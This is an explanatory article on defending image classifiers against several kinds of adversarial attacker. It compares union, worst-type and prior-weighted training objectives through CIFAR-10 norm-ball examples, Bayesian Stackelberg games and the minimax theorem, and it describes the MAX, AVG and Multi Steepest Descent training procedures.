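# Defending against several types of attacker: unions of threat models and Bayesian priors

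## Attackers, defenders and what each knows

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on trained models and defenses against them. An attacker alters an input so that the model makes a mistake, and a defender tries to build a model that still responds correctly. Most published defenses are designed for one kind of attack, but a defender often does not know which kind will come. The defender can use robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that plans for worst cases, by listing the attacks worth fearing and training the model against the worst of them. Another option is to use game theory, assigning a probability to each kind of attacker and choosing the defense with the best expected result. The two approaches can lead to different defenses for the same system.

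### One classifier and three attackers

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, into ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so the classifier's input is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Three people want it to mislabel a photograph of a cat.

The noise attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The few-pixel attacker may change up to four pixels to any colour. The rotating attacker may only rotate the picture, by up to 30 degrees. A person would still see a cat in any of the resulting pictures.

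A *threat model* states what an attacker may do, knows and wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense, because without one nobody could show the defense to be wrong. If a defender claims only to withstand the noise attacker, a successful rotation attack is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models for a similar reason.

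The "may do" part of a threat model specifies the *perturbation set*, the set of changes the attacker can make to an input. The rotating attacker can vary only the angle, while the noise attacker can vary 3,072 numbers, each within a very small range.

Attackers also differ in what they want. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, the only error of interest may be a malicious program that passes as benign. An *attacker type* is therefore defined by the actions an attacker can take and its payoffs, meaning what each outcome is worth to it. Two people who can add the same noise belong to different types if one gains from any wrong label and the other gains only when a cat is labeled a dog.

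NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box (the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data), black-box (the attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to send queries) and gray-box attacks in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical. Even so, Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a defense should not depend on keeping its method secret. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box attacker limited to the same perturbation set, but the reverse does not hold.

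The attacker knows the defender's model, but the defender may not know what sort of attacker to expect. For example, NIST reports that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, some used deepfakes, and some showed images or videos of somebody else.

### How large is a change?

Researchers usually describe perturbation sets by size, and there is more than one way to measure size. Write δ for the change, a list of numbers to add to the picture. For p of 1 or more, its ℓp norm is

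$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and the ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is simply the largest entry in absolute value. Suppose a picture had only three numbers and the change were δ = (3, −4, 0). Then:

- ℓ∞ norm: the largest of 3, 4 and 0, which is 4
- ℓ2 norm: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5
- ℓ1 norm: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7

A *norm ball* is the set of all changes whose norm is at most a fixed radius. The change (3, −4, 0) lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4 but outside the ℓ1 ball of radius 6, while (6, 0, 0) lies inside the ℓ1 ball but outside the ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every entry at once by up to the radius, whereas an ℓ1 ball limits the total absolute change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few entries.

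The gap becomes very wide in 3,072 dimensions. The noise attacker's perturbation set is exactly the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) pairs this radius with two others commonly used for CIFAR-10, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The rest of this table follows by arithmetic.

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
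| Common radius | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Noise of 8/255 on every number | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Four pixels turned from black to white | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Full-strength noise just fits in the ℓ∞ ball, but its ℓ1 norm is eight times the ℓ1 ball's radius. Repainting four pixels makes a change that just fits in the ℓ1 ball and exceeds the ℓ∞ ball's radius by a factor of about 32.

At an ℓ1 radius of 12, neither the ℓ1 ball nor the ℓ∞ ball contains the other. If the ℓ1 radius were no larger than the ℓ∞ radius, the ℓ1 ball would sit inside the ℓ∞ ball, and if it were 96.4 or more, the ℓ∞ ball would sit inside the ℓ1 ball. In either case, a defense against the larger ball would cover both. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, ran ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks on normally trained models, with different radii, and found that neither attack produced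 an adversarial example inside the other attack's ball.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls together also don't cover the ℓ2 ball. For example, changing one number by slightly more than 8/255 and the other 3,071 by about 0.004 each gives a perturbation just outside both balls, but its ℓ2 norm is only about 0.22, well within the usual radius of 0.5.

The few-pixel attacker's rule limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so the set of allowed changes is not, strictly speaking, a norm ball. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes two resulting difficulties. First, the set is non-convex, because averaging a change to four pixels with a change to four others gives a change to eight, which the rule forbids. Second, a single permitted step is large, since a pixel can go from black to white in one move. The ℓ1 ball of radius 12 is a convenient stand-in because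 it contains every change to four pixels, but it also contains many changes the few-pixel attacker cannot make, such as very faint noise across the whole picture.

None of these balls covers rotation. Rotating a picture that has a sharp edge between black and white completely flips pixels along the edge, so the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1 although a viewer hardly notices. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of rotation on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.6% accuracy. Random rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered accuracy to 75.4%. When the attacker could try 31 angles for each picture and keep the most damaging one, accuracy fell to 24.7%.

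The researcher therefore chooses the norm, and no fact about attackers dictates it. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p between 1 and 2 and found that values from 1.3 to 1.5, which hardly anyone uses, gave the best compromise between sparse and smooth changes. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited as descriptions of real threats, but defend them as a well-defined place to start, because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against something more realistic. Much of the field has started with them, considering one norm ball at a time. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 98 models for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and 20 for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

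### Training against one perturbation set

The standard defense against a single set is *adversarial training*, which means training the model on attacked inputs and recomputing the attacks as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

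Here θ is the model's weights, x is a picture drawn from the distribution 𝒟, y is its correct label, and S is the perturbation set. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change to each picture that makes the loss largest. The outer part chooses the weights that make the average of these largest losses over pictures as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

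Nobody can try every change in S, so the inner maximum has to be approximated, usually by projected gradient descent. The method starts from a random change inside S. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the picture's 3,072 numbers rises. It then adjusts the change slightly to raise the loss and, if the result is outside S, moves it back to the nearest point in S. After the last step, the weights are updated using the altered picture with its correct label. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps per picture, each a quarter of the radius.

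Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) describe how the best step depends on the norm in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Suppose the gradient at the three-number picture is (3, −4, 0) and the step may have size 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best step is (1, −1, 0), which changes every number with a nonzero gradient by the full amount, for a predicted rise in loss of 3 + 4 = 7. Under ℓ2, it is (0.6, −0.8, 0), which follows the direction of the gradient, for a predicted rise of 5. Under ℓ1, it is (0, −1, 0), which changes only the number with the steepest gradient, for a predicted rise of 4.

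Encouraging evidence suggests that the approximation is good for ℓ∞ noise. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concede that an isolated, much worse change could still exist, though gradient methods would struggle to find it.

The other two attackers are harder to imitate. The gradient is a poor predictor of what happens when a pixel jumps from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel to the attack late in the search, and reports correlations of only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models. For rotations combined with small shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found that a standard classifier kept 62.7% accuracy against gradient steps but only 2.8% against an exhaustive search over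 a grid of angles and shifts. Even ten random tries reduced accuracy more than the gradient method did. A defender who trained only against gradient steps would therefore be preparing for a much weaker rotation attack than they may face.

When adversarial training works, it protects mainly against the set of perturbations used in training. Croce and Hein report a network trained against ℓ∞ noise that classifies 48.1% of test pictures correctly under ℓ∞ attack but only 7.7% under ℓ1 attack at radius 12. Engstrom and colleagues trained a classifier against ℓ∞ noise, and its accuracy under the worst rotation was 21.0%, slightly lower than the standard classifier's. The defender also can't rely on training a classifier for each attack and letting them vote, because an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, may be robust to neither (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019, *Adversarial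 Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*).

### Leader, follower and prior

The training formula describes a game in which the defender moves first by fixing the weights, and the attacker replies to those weights. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a *leader* commits to a strategy and a *follower* observes it and responds in its own interest. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of a guard who must patrol several areas and a robber who watches the patrols before choosing where to strike. Its simplest illustration is a table of payoffs that lists the leader's payoff before the follower's.

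| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play a, which gives it more whatever the follower does. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead visibly commits to b, the follower prefers d, and the leader gets 3. The leader can do better still by committing to a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over actions, such as tossing a fair coin between a and b. The follower then expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so it plays d and the leader averages 3.5.

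For the image classifier, a mixed strategy could mean keeping several models and drawing one at random for each query. The follower knows the probabilities but not which model is drawn. Carlini and colleagues likewise allow the defender in a white-box evaluation to keep fresh random draws secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Adversarial training assumes this, since the attacker maximizes the loss that the defender minimizes. The game in the table is not zero-sum, so the follower's selfish reply to b could also suit the leader. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best reply always hurts the leader most. Whether real attackers fit that description is an empirical question. A robber, for example, wants the money and gains nothing from embarrassing the guard.

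Finally, the leader may not know which type of follower it faces. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the follower has one of several types, and the leader has a *prior*, which is the probability it assigns to each type before seeing which one it faces. A defender of the image classifier might assign a probability of 80% to the noise attacker and 10% each to the few-pixel and rotating attackers.

Suppose this defender must choose between two models, with invented error rates. Model A mislabels 40% of pictures under every attack. Model B mislabels 20% under noise and 60% under each of the other two attacks. Under the 80-10-10 prior, model B has an expected error of 28%, and it remains the better choice as long as noise attackers make up more than half of the total. A defender who prepares for the worst of the three attackers picks model A.

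A defender can prepare for the worst attack on the list or for a weighted mixture of attackers. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst case more natural for security, and they let the attacker choose the most damaging kind of change for each picture. This is reasonable if anyone who can add noise to a picture can rotate it just as easily. Paruchuri and colleagues weight the attacker types, which makes sense if attackers differ in their abilities and aims and the defender has some reason to believe weights like 80, 10 and 10.

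## Three objectives and when they agree

A defender who has listed several attacker types needs a single number to minimize. The union, worst-type and prior-weighted objectives each compute one from that list. For any fixed model, the three values are always in the same order, but different models can minimize them. Under certain conditions, minimizing the worst-type objective amounts to minimizing the prior-weighted objective with a particular, pessimistic prior.

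### Definitions and ordering

Number the types from 1 to K, and write S_k for the perturbation set of type k. (A rotation counts as the change it makes to the picture in question.) Suppose for now that every type wants the defender's loss to be as high as possible. The expected loss under type k is then

$$R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

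which is what ordinary adversarial training against S_k alone tries to minimize. With π_k for the prior probability of type k, the three objectives are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{union:}\quad & U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k}\ \max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]\\
\text{worst-type:}\quad & W(\theta) = \max_k R_k(\theta)\\
\text{prior-weighted:}\quad & B_\pi(\theta) = \sum_k \pi_k R_k(\theta)
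\end{aligned}$$

Under the union objective, the attacker may pick the most damaging change from any of the sets, separately for each input. Maini and colleagues train with this objective, and *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) minimizes the same objective for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. Under the worst-type objective, each attacker is limited to its own set, and the defender considers only the type that does the most damage on average. The prior-weighted objective averages the damage over the types.

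For every model and every prior,

$$B_\pi(\theta) \;\le\; W(\theta) \;\le\; U(\theta)$$

The left inequality holds because a weighted average of numbers can't exceed the largest of them. The right one holds because, on each input, the worst change from all the sets together does at least as much damage as the worst change from any single type's set. The expected loss U is therefore at least as large as every R_k, including the largest R_k.

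All three values can differ on a set of ten inputs. Suppose type A makes the model misclassify inputs 1, 2 and 3, and type B makes it misclassify inputs 3 and 4. Type A's error rate is 30% and type B's is 20%.

- Prior-weighted, with equal weights: (30% + 20%) / 2 = 25%
- Worst-type: 30%
- Union: inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 all fall to some attack, so 40%

Union accuracy is therefore 60%, which is a union error of 40%. The two error rates alone don't determine this figure. Type B would still have a 20% error rate if it had broken inputs 2 and 3 instead, but the union error would have been 30%. If it had broken inputs 4 and 5, the union error would have been 50%. So an evaluator has to record which inputs each attack breaks to compute the union figure.

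The worst-type and union values are equal only when a single type is the most damaging on essentially every input. This happens with nested norm balls, because the attacker with the larger ball can make any perturbation the other can. The prior-weighted and worst-type values are equal only when the prior puts all its weight on the type with the highest expected loss, or on types tied for the highest.

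For any one model, the union objective gives the most cautious value and the prior-weighted objective the least, with the worst-type objective in between. This ordering doesn't determine which model is best under each objective. In the earlier example with noise, few-pixel and rotating attackers, the even model, with 40% errors under every attack, did better under the worst-type objective. The uneven model, with 20% errors under noise and 60% under each of the others, did better under the 80-10-10 prior.

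The union objective could favor either model, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same pictures. Suppose the three attacks fool the even model on mostly different pictures. Each fools it on 40% of them, so together they could fool it on every picture. Suppose also that the few-pixel and rotation attacks fool the uneven model on the same 60% of pictures, and that the noise attack fools it only on some of those. Its union error is then 60%, and the union objective favors the uneven model, as the 80-10-10 prior does, while the worst-type objective favors the even model.

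### Equal weights are a prior

Tramèr and Boneh studied two ways of training against several attacks. Their "max" risk is the union objective. Their "avg" risk is the expected value of the average loss over the attacks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_k(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The right-hand side is the prior-weighted objective with π_k = 1/K. Maini and colleagues use the same objective without dividing by K, which multiplies every model's score by K and doesn't change which model is best.

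Minimizing the "avg" risk is also the defender's problem in a Bayesian Stackelberg game where the defender leads by committing to the model's weights θ. An action for an attacker of type k is a plan that assigns each input a change from S_k. If the attacker's payoff is the defender's loss, the best plan assigns each input the most damaging change, and the defender's loss is then exactly R_k(θ). Averaging over the types with prior probabilities π_k gives Σ π_k R_k(θ), which is the "avg" risk when the probabilities are equal.

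The formal definition of the game in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) gives all types the same list of actions, so an attack that a type cannot carry out has to be listed with a payoff so low that the type never chooses it. The follower also breaks ties in the leader's favor. This makes no difference here, since two attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, but it can matter a good deal in other games.

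Once "avg" is written as a game, its equal weights look like a fairly strong assumption, because they depend on how the defender lists the types. Splitting type A from the ten-input example into two types with identical abilities raises the "avg" error from 25% to (30% + 30% + 20%) / 3, or about 26.7%, although the attackers haven't changed. The worst-type and union values stay the same. Similarly, a defender who lists three norm balls and one rotation attack gives norm-bounded attackers 75% of the weight, intentionally or not.

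The payoffs are also an assumption. Bollini and colleagues call it unreasonable to suppose that a leader knows the payoffs of every possible follower, since in a security game the defender would have to know which targets every kind of malicious attacker prefers. The "avg" risk avoids this problem by assuming that every attacker wants to maximize the defender's loss. An attacker with a different aim may choose a less damaging attack, so R_k is an upper limit on the harm that type k does.

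### An attacker who can switch

The union objective is a worst-type objective for a longer list of types, although it seems different from the other two objectives because it has no separate types.

Let a rule r assign one of the K attack methods to each input, and treat each possible rule as a type. An attacker of type r uses the most damaging change that the assigned method allows, which gives an expected loss of

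$$R_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_{r(x,y)}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The worst rule assigns to each input whichever method does the most damage there. Nothing links the assignment for one input to the assignment for another, so the rule can reach the maximum on all of them at once, and

$$\max_r R_r(\theta) = U(\theta)$$

The ten-input example has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. Two of them, "always A" and "always B", are the original types. A rule that assigns A to inputs 1, 2 and 3 and B to input 4 breaks all four, whatever it assigns to the other six inputs.

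The defender can also include the switching attacker as one of the types. If 45% of attackers can only use method A, 45% can only use method B and 10% can use both, the expected error is 0.45 × 30% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.10 × 40% = 26.5%. The union objective is the case in which the switching attacker has prior probability 1.

The worst-type and union objectives differ only in whether the maximum over types is outside or inside the average over inputs. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) expresses this through weights. Suppose an adversary maximizes the weighted sum of the losses by choosing nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The sum is linear in the weights, so the adversary can do no better than to put all the weight on the largest loss. This gives the worst-type objective if the adversary chooses the weights once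 for the whole population, and the union objective, which the paper uses for adversarial training, if it can choose new weights for each input.

They also add a penalty that grows as the weights move away from equality:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_k w_k R_k(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_k\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

When γ is near zero, the adversary concentrates on the worst type, and when γ is very large, the weights stay equal. For the ten inputs, with the error rates written as fractions (0.3 and 0.2), a γ of 0.2 gives type A a weight of 0.75. The weighted error is then 27.5%, halfway between "avg" and the error on the worst type. Wang and colleagues introduced the penalty partly because training becomes unstable when all the weight can jump from one attack to another.

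Not every attacker can switch attacks. Someone who has paid for a silicone mask to fool an identity check may be unable to make a deepfake.

### The least favorable prior

The worst-type objective doesn't use a prior, which is part of its appeal to a defender who doesn't know how common each attacker type is. In many cases, though, the best defense under this objective is also the best defense for one particular prior.

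For each prior, let V(π) be the lowest prior-weighted loss the defender can achieve if that prior is correct:

$$V(\pi) = \min_\theta \sum_k \pi_k R_k(\theta)$$

The *least favorable prior* is the one that makes V(π) as high as possible. Since the prior-weighted loss of a model never exceeds its worst-type loss, it is always true that

$$\max_\pi\,\min_\theta \sum_k \pi_k R_k(\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\,\max_k R_k(\theta)$$

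On the left, the defender knows the prior and adapts to it. On the right, the defender has to pick a defense before learning which type is coming. The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928, gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. For a finite list of types with bounded losses, either of these is enough, along with the technical requirement that the best defenses exist:

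- Convexity: the average of any two available defenses is also available, and its loss under each type is no higher than the average of their losses.
- Randomization: the defender may draw the defense at random, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw.

Randomization works because it produces the convexity that the original defenses may lack, since any average of two probability distributions is another probability distribution. An attacker who must choose one change against a mixture of models also does no more damage than one who can see which model was drawn and tailor the change to it.

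Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a version of the theorem for a decision maker who plays against Nature. Here, Nature's move is the attacker's type and the loss is R_k, which already includes the attacker's response to the defense. Grünwald and Dawid treat V(π) as a generalized entropy, so they call the least favorable prior a maximum entropy distribution. Their theorem also covers a defender who thinks only some priors are plausible, provided the set of plausible priors is closed and convex.

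Now suppose the two sides are equal, and call their common value v. Let θ* be a defense with the lowest possible worst-type loss, and let π* be the least favorable prior. Then

$$v = \min_\theta \sum_k \pi^*_k R_k(\theta)\;\le\;\sum_k \pi^*_k R_k(\theta^*)\;\le\;\max_k R_k(\theta^*) = v$$

The chain starts and ends at v, so both inequalities are equalities. The left equality means that no defense does better than θ* against π*. So θ*, which minimizes the worst-type loss, is also optimal for a defender whose prior is π*. The right equality means that every type with positive weight in π* causes the same loss, v, and any type that causes less gets zero weight.

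Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, turn this relationship into a procedure. It starts with equal weights on the types. In each round, it finds the best defense for the current weights and then shifts weight toward the types that have caused the most loss so far. After T rounds, the defender draws one of the T defenses at random. With m types and losses between 0 and 1, the worst-type loss of this mixture exceeds the best possible by at most

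$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}}$$

If the solver only gets within some factor of the best prior-weighted loss in each round, the same factor carries over to the final guarantee. This is useful for neural networks, where nobody expects exact solutions. But with three attacker types, the formula gives 879 rounds to bring the excess down to 5 percentage points, and each round could mean training a network from scratch. Far fewer rounds may be enough, because the bound covers the worst case, and some training methods adjust the attack weights within a single run.

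### One guard and two targets

A small patrol game, much simpler than the ones Paruchuri and colleagues solve, makes the least favorable prior easier to picture. One guard covers target A with probability c and otherwise covers target B. A type 1 robber attacks only A and does 10 units of damage if it is unguarded. A type 2 robber attacks only B and does 4. The robbers know c but not where the guard is tonight. The expected losses are

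$$R_1 = 10(1-c), \qquad R_2 = 4c$$

Raising c lowers the loss from type 1 and increases the loss from type 2, so the larger of the two losses is lowest where they are equal. Setting 10(1 − c) = 4c gives c = 5/7 and a loss of 20/7, or about 2.86, against either robber.

Now give type 1 a prior probability of p. The expected loss is

$$10p(1-c) + 4(1-p)c = 10p + (4-14p)\,c$$

If p is below 2/7, the coefficient of c is positive and the guard should always cover B. If p is above 2/7, the guard should always cover A. At exactly 2/7, the coefficient is zero and the loss is 20/7 whatever the guard does. This is the least favorable prior, because the guard's best response to any other prior gives a lower loss.

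| Patrol | Loss under type 1 | Loss under type 2 | Worst type | Equal prior | Least favorable prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (c = 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.86 |
| c = 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Always B (c = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.86 |

With an equal prior, the guard should stay at A all night, which lowers the expected loss to 2. This stops every type 1 robber but leaves B unguarded, so every type 2 robber does the full 4 units of damage. The tradeoff is worthwhile as long as type 1 robbers actually make up more than 2/7 of all robbers.

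The least favorable prior makes type 1 the less likely type, although type 1 can do more damage. This is because the guard is worst off when the prior gives no reason to prefer either target, and if type 1 were common, the guard's decision would be easy.

The last column shows that all three patrols do equally well against the least favorable prior, including "always B", which loses 10 if a type 1 robber turns up. The worst-type defense is optimal against that prior, but other defenses that are also optimal against it may do very badly in the worst case, so finding the prior is not enough to choose a safe defense. Grünwald and Dawid describe the same problem in a game of guessing a binary outcome, where the least favorable distribution is a fair coin. Every way of guessing is optimal against a fair coin, but only guessing at random with equal probabilities is safe whatever the true distribution.

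Prior-weighted defenses can therefore also change abruptly when the prior changes slightly. A guard who thinks 28% of robbers are type 1 should always cover B, and a guard who thinks the figure is 29% should always cover A.

In this game, the union loss equals the worst-type loss. A robber who could attack either target would cause a loss of 10(1 − c) or 4c, whichever is larger, and the worst single type causes the same loss. The two objectives differed in the ten-input example because type A was more damaging on some inputs and type B on another. This game has only one situation, so an attacker can't do more damage by switching types between situations.

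### Why one network may fall short

If the guard cannot randomize and must commit to one target, the lowest worst-type loss is 4, achieved by always covering A. The highest value of V(π) is still 20/7, so the two sides of the minimax inequality are no longer equal and the derivation above fails.

A defender with a single deterministic neural network is in a similar position. The loss is not a convex function of the weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks may not produce a good network. Zhang and Wang, for instance, connect a network trained against ℓ1 attacks to one trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a curved path through weight space, and they have to train the bend in the curve so that the networks along it have low loss.

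Without convexity, the model with the lowest error against its worst attacker type may not minimize average error under any prior. Suppose a defender has three networks, with error rates invented for illustration.

| | Under noise | Under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise specialist | 10% | 60% |
| Rotation specialist | 60% | 10% |
| Generalist | 40% | 40% |

The worst-type objective selects the generalist. But for any prior over the two attackers, at least one of the specialists has an expected error of 35% or less, so no weighting of the two attacks selects the generalist. If the defender may toss a fair coin between the specialists for each query, the expected error is at most 35% under either attack, which beats the generalist on the worst-type objective as well.

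Randomizing can help even against a single attacker type. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line. Half of the data sits at 0 with the label −1, and the other half is split evenly between the positions −1 and +1, with the label +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns the label +1 only to points left of −1/2, and another assigns it only to points right of +1/2. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point. If the defender tosses a coin between them, moving a point from 0 to the left or right fools only one of the two. This halves the error on the points at 0, so the overall error falls from 100% to 75%.

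The same paper's main theorem is that the minimax equality holds for randomized classifiers in this game, under mild conditions on the loss. Meunier and colleagues also prove the equality for deterministic classifiers when the loss and the set of parameters are convex. They note that this second result has limited use, because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the error rate under attack.

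Their experiment suggests that the practical gain may be small. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ noise of radius 8/255, mixtures of adversarially trained networks beat a single one by a little more than 1 percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The experiment involved only one attack, so it doesn't establish how much a defender would gain by mixing networks trained against different attacks.

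A deployed mixture must also keep drawing a classifier at random for each query. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) studies a learner that must do well on each of k data distributions, which here correspond to attacker types. In one of its examples, each of k classifiers is always wrong on a different distribution and correct on the rest. Drawing a new classifier for every query gives an error of 1/k on every distribution, or 10% with ten classifiers. If a company instead draws one of the ten and ships it to all its customers, that classifier fails completely on one distribution.

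Larsen and colleagues prove that turning a randomized classifier into an equally good deterministic one is computationally hard in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The conversion becomes feasible when all the distributions agree on how to label each input. Image attacks usually meet this condition, since rotating a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label. But the result also requires the distributions to stay fixed, and an attacker who can study the finished classifier will change them by computing new attacks against it.

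Another deterministic defense is to run all the networks and average their predicted probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that if the loss is convex in the prediction, as the usual training loss for classifiers is, the averaged model does at least as well against every type of attacker as a random draw from the same networks. This holds even when attackers respond to the averaged model, because its loss is no higher than the random draw's expected loss for any change they might make. However, the guarantee applies only to the loss, and a model with a lower average loss can still make more mistakes. The result is therefore compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's finding that a combination of two specialists may be robust to neither attack.

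### What the defender has to assume

The three objectives also differ in how they treat people who don't attack. A benign user can be modeled as a type that can only leave the input unchanged. If every attacker can also leave the input unchanged, a benign user never causes a higher loss than an attacker. Adding benign users to the list therefore doesn't change the worst-type or union value, even if nearly all of the system's users are benign.

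Mistakes the model makes without any attack can dominate a prior-weighted objective. Suppose that in the ten-input example the model gets input 3 wrong even without an attack, and that 90% of users are benign, 5% are type A and 5% are type B. The expected error is 0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% + 0.05 × 20% = 11.5%, and most of it comes from ordinary mistakes. A defender with this prior might well give up some robustness to get input 3 right.

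All three objectives take the distribution of inputs as given. They don't cover an attacker who can choose which picture to submit and keeps submitting the one that works, unless the defender changes the distribution to match those choices.

| | Union | Worst-type | Prior-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between attacks | Any attack on the list, chosen separately for each input | Each type keeps to its own set | Each type keeps to its own set, but the list can include a type that switches |
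| How often each type comes | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, as the prior |
| What attackers want | The highest loss for the defender; with other aims, the value is an upper limit | The highest loss for the defender; with other aims, the value is an upper limit | The same under "avg"; a general Bayesian Stackelberg game gives each type its own payoffs, which the defender must know |
| Benign users | No effect on the value | No effect on the value | One more type, weighted by its share of users |

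## Training one model against a union of attacks

Training against the union objective depends on which changes to the input the attacks find, so two procedures with the same objective can produce very different models.

### MAX and AVG

Tramèr and Boneh turned their "max" and "avg" risks into training procedures, which later papers call MAX and AVG. Suppose the defender wants to resist attacks within an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 ball. For each training picture, both procedures run a separate gradient attack inside each ball, producing three altered copies. MAX updates the weights using only the copy with the highest loss. AVG uses all three, weighted equally.

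In theory, MAX is a better way to pursue union accuracy than AVG, which minimizes a different quantity, the prior-weighted objective with equal weight on each attack. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximizing point, so a defender who has found the worst change can hold it fixed and update the model's weights as usual. But Maini and colleagues point out that the theorem requires the exact maximum, which gradient attacks only approximate.

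### Multi Steepest Descent

The attacks in MAX and AVG share no information, since each one searches a single ball from start to finish. Maini and colleagues designed Multi Steepest Descent (MSD) to search all the balls together. It keeps one change δ per picture and, at every step, tries one move for each norm:

```
MSD(picture x, label y, model weights θ):
    δ ← 0
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
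        for each norm p in {∞, 2, 1}:
            v ← steepest step of size α_p under norm p, given g
            δ_p ← projection of δ + v onto the norm-p ball of radius ε_p
        δ ← whichever of δ_∞, δ_2, δ_1 gives the highest loss
    return δ
```

The defender then updates the weights using x + δ, as in ordinary adversarial training. Every step ends with a projection, so the final δ always lies in at least one of the allowed balls. The steps leading to it can use different norms, especially early on. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the first ℓ∞ step changes every number in the image by 0.003. That change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.17 and an ℓ1 norm of 9.2, so it fits inside all three balls, and the next step can use any norm.

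A pure ℓ1 step changes only one number in the input, so the attack progresses very slowly. Maini and colleagues therefore spread each ℓ1 step over 5 to 20 numbers, choosing how many at random.

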